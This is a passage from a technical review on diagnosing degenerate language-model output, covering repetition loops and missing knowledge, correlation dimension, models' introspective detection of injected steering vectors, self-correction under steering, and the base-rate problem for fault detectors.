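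None of the seven cases has been fully shown to involve an attractor in ordinary text generation. The two experiments that come closest, Vera Zúñiga's census and repeated paraphrasing, discard the earlier text. Where the table lists "not tested", an attractor is at most an assumption.

### One symptom with several causes

Repetition alone doesn't identify the cause, because it occurs in six of the seven cases. It can come from greedy decoding, a hard reasoning step, a missing massive activation, a glitch token, excessive steering or a corrupted cache. Even loops with identical wording can differ inside the model. Mahaut and Franzon found different attention heads active after different prompts. Foreign characters are ambiguous too, because they can come from ordinary language confusion, a sampling bug or a deleted weight.

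A single cause can also have several symptoms. Steering too hard can lead to a loop, a broken-off answer or a jumble of related words. One bug in SGLang apparently gave one user nonsense and gave others fluent text from different customers' requests.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives two examples of models that failed to stop. Given a meaningless string, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 wrote that it should ask for clarification, then analysed the string for another 19,498 tokens until it reached the length limit. A Qwen3.5 model settled on a short request for clarification and labelled it as final, but kept returning to the same closing passage. If we measured only the length of the answers, we would count these as the same failure, even though the first model never settled on an answer and the second already had one.

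A symptom can still be useful evidence of its cause. Suppose that in every million answers, a cache fault damages 400 and makes 100 of them loop, while another 1,000 loop without the fault. Seeing one of these 1,100 loops raises the probability of a cache fault from 0.04 percent to about 9 percent, but the loop is still ten times as likely to have occurred without the fault. A symptom that almost never appears in undamaged answers would be much stronger evidence.

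### Repetition as a sign of not knowing

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, proposed that models fall back on repetition when they lack the knowledge to continue. They tested this by asking models to list more facts than exist. Each of the 95 questions in their main set asks for 25 items but has at most 15 correct answers. One, for example, asks for the colours of the Olympic rings, of which there are only five. The researchers mostly used greedy decoding, and labelled each item a model listed as correct, invented or repeated.

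When asked for 25 items, small Pythia models mostly repeated ones they had already listed. Larger models repeated less and gave more correct answers, but they also invented more. The same shift occurred with longer training and usually with instruction tuning. When the questions were about people who don't exist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15 percent in models with under a billion parameters to more than 30 percent in larger ones. The pattern was the same when the prompt didn't ask for 25 items. From smaller to larger Pythia models, repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, while invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

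Within a single list, the models usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. Ivgi and colleagues found that this order was very unlikely to arise by chance, but it follows partly from the set-up, because an item can only count as a repeat if it has appeared before, and the correct answers always run out before the list ends. The set-up doesn't require invented items to come before repeats, so that part of the order is more informative.

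Raising the sampling temperature of Pythia-12B led to fewer repetitions and more fabricated answers. Temperature does not change what a model has learned, so the decoding rule partly determined whether missing knowledge led to repetition or fabrication. Checking only for repetition would therefore overlook missing knowledge in larger models and at higher temperatures, where the same gap leads to a plausible false answer.

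The experiment shows that a model without the facts often repeats itself, but repetition may also have other causes. Mahaut and Franzon's loops followed ordinary text, with no question to answer, and the repeated phrase had a high probability from its first cycle. Pipis and colleagues plotted the highest next-token probability in two looping answers to competition problems, and it rose toward 1 once the final loop had begun.

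Ivgi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that the model's uncertainty may not show in the logits because a fallback can raise the scores of certain tokens once the model has adopted it. That may well be right, but it makes the idea hard to test with probabilities, since a confident loop would fit it as well as a hesitant one. The evidence is most consistent with uncertainty being one way a loop can start, and the Gemma 4 model that filled the end of its list of constellations with "Volans" is a good example. Once the loop is visible, the next-token probabilities no longer show whether uncertainty started it.

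### Loss of dimension

The whole path of next-token probabilities may reveal more than the entropy at a single step. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) introduced the correlation dimension in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* and later used it to study damping of the value cache. A lower dimension means the path returns more often to places it has already visited.

Doubling the distance within which two points count as close gives about 3.6 times as many close pairs at a dimension of 1.83, and about 90 times as many at 6.5. If a loop of 20 tokens produced exactly the same 20 points in every cycle, about one pair in 20 would coincide. Those pairs would count as close however small the distance, so the dimension would be zero.

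Two points are close when the model expects nearly the same next token at two places in the text. Du and Tanaka-Ishii interpret the passage between them as one that could be skipped with little effect on what follows. Under well-trained models, articles from a philosophy encyclopedia had a dimension of about 6.5 and program code had one of about 5. Randomly shuffled text had a dimension above 10, and explicitly repetitive text averaged 1.83. The dimension of real loops may stay above zero because the probabilities keep changing slightly from one cycle to the next.

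The researchers also tested less obvious failures. They had GPT-4o write both normal and deliberately bad answers to 20 general questions, then measured all the answers with Falcon3-10B.

| Type of answer | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

All three kinds of bad answer had a lower dimension than the normal ones, whereas perplexity fell for two and rose for the third, so dimension is a better general warning sign. But it is worse at identifying what went wrong, because it hardly separates repetitive from incoherent text, which perplexity separates easily. It may also miss some kinds of incoherence, since shuffling words raises it.

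GPT-4o was working normally when it wrote the bad answers, and a different model then read them. The experiment therefore measures how an undisturbed model represents bad text, and can't show whether a disturbed model's own state has lost dimension. The later work on the value cache is better evidence of such a loss, because the dimension fell there as the model's own text began to loop.

A low dimension can also come from missing knowledge. On one encyclopedia article full of obscure scholars' names, the five models with a dimension below 5 invented names when asked to complete the list. The two that recalled real names had dimensions of 6.68 and 8.49. This is only one article, but it suggests that a dimension threshold meant to detect loops would also flag some fluent text with invented names.

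Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe degeneration as a sudden and usually irreversible collapse onto a low-dimensional attractor. They offer this as a way of thinking about the problem and did not disturb a collapsed model to see whether it would collapse again. Their measure requires all the logits, which closed models don't normally provide, and a text long enough to count recurrences. This makes it more useful for studying a failure afterwards than for catching one early.

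### Asking the model

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether something is wrong. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this by steering Claude models with a vector for a word such as "dust". Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently said yes and named the concept before using the word in any other way.

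At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42 percent of trials with an injection and 20 percent of trials without one. Its answers suggested that it had noticed the injection itself in only two of the 50 trials with an injection.

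Random vectors, which are closer to an accidental fault, had to be injected more strongly, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 in 100. Lindsey also found that strong injections dominated the answer and eventually produced garbled text. Self-report therefore fails when the disturbance is strong enough to cause the visible failures in the table of seven cases.

Two later studies repeated the test on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focused on Gemma 3 27B.

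| Model | Detects an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (must also name the concept) | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before instruction training | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% |

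The model in the last row answered yes just as often without an injection, and these false alarms mean that its answers can't show whether an injection occurred. Macar and colleagues traced detection in the trained model to two groups of features. The first, in layers soon after the injection, responds to unusual activations and suppresses the second, a later group that promotes the answer "No".

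Noticing a disturbance is much easier than identifying it. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it was. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to the input. A model that reports an injection may therefore have detected only that something is odd.

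In smaller models, even the "yes" can be misleading. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that an injection made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to say yes to everything. The shift was as large for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, as for questions about the injection. The researchers then asked the model which of ten sentences contained the injection, which a general bias toward "yes" wouldn't help it answer. The model was always right at the best layer and strength, but averaged over all settings it was right 16.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

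In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed. Their answers scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Linear probes on the activations of two of the models detected the same changes with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 200 test trials correctly. The activations contained the information, but the models' answers didn't reflect it without special training. The near-chance score doesn't directly contradict the positive results above, because they come from models of different sizes and different kinds of intervention.

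### Correcting course under steering

A model might act on a disturbance without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward something unrelated. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering was still on.

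Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way in 7.4 percent of answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 percent. The improvement rate was below 1 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and in the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. McKenzie and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of model size from the effects of architecture or training, and that they counted only corrections the model put into words.

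A restart could come from the model monitoring its own activations or from it reading the text so far. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of the off-topic answers to the same model without steering. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent with steering, and about 95 percent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50 percent with steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, as they conclude. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by scoring only the first token of the model's report, before there is any answer to read.

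The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of the steered model's continuations under three conditions, using 447 of its corrected answers. The continuations scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after on-topic text from an unsteered model, and 54.5 after the steered model's own correction. On-topic text thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from internal resistance to steering, or from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text.

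Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful corrections from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while switching off random features did not. Some internal features therefore contribute to self-correction, but they may respond to the off-topic text and not to the steering. Corrections were most common at moderate steering strengths. With stronger steering, the output degraded into repetition and the model recovered less often.

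### Alarms and laboratory probes

False alarms, already a problem in predicting reasoning loops, are a bigger one when faults are rarer. Suppose 4 in 10,000 answers are faulty, in line with the 3 to 5 in Z.ai's load tests. A detector catches 95 percent of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound ones. In 10,000 answers, it catches 3.8 faulty ones on average and flags about 100 sound ones:

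$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0004 \times 0.95}{0.0004 \times 0.95 + 0.9996 \times 0.01} \approx 0.037$$

The detector is right about 4 percent of the time it goes off. The same detector looks very different when faults are more common:

| Share of answers that are faulty | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 50% | 99% |

Laboratory tests are often close to the last row, and live services to the first. If 4 answers in 10,000 are faulty, the detector can flag only about one in 2,600 sound answers for half of its alarms to be right. Measuring a rate that low takes many thousands of sound answers. Lindsey's experiment had no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

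Regenerating every flagged answer would add only about 1 percent to the work in this example, so even this alarm could be worth having. A second check also helps, as it does in the search for glitch tokens. If a second detector had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 78 percent of the answers flagged by both would be faulty. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both detectors respond to predictable text. For example, a long table of zeros could trigger both a loop classifier and Z.ai's acceptance-rate alarm.

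Base rates matter less for a laboratory probe, which tests whether the activations contain some information. Accuracy well above chance on a balanced sample is enough to show that they do. Ferrara's probes meet this standard, as does the use of norm growth to tell natural activations from synthetic ones. The standard is too low for an alarm, as the method for predicting reasoning loops met it and still flagged many normal outputs.

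A probe trained to distinguish one kind of disturbance from normal operation may not identify the cause. It might respond the same way to a steering vector, a damaged cache and an unusual prompt. To test this, researchers would have to produce the same visible loop in several ways and check whether the probe can tell the causes apart. Mahaut and Franzon took a first step by comparing identical loops after two kinds of prompt, but both loops came from an undamaged model.
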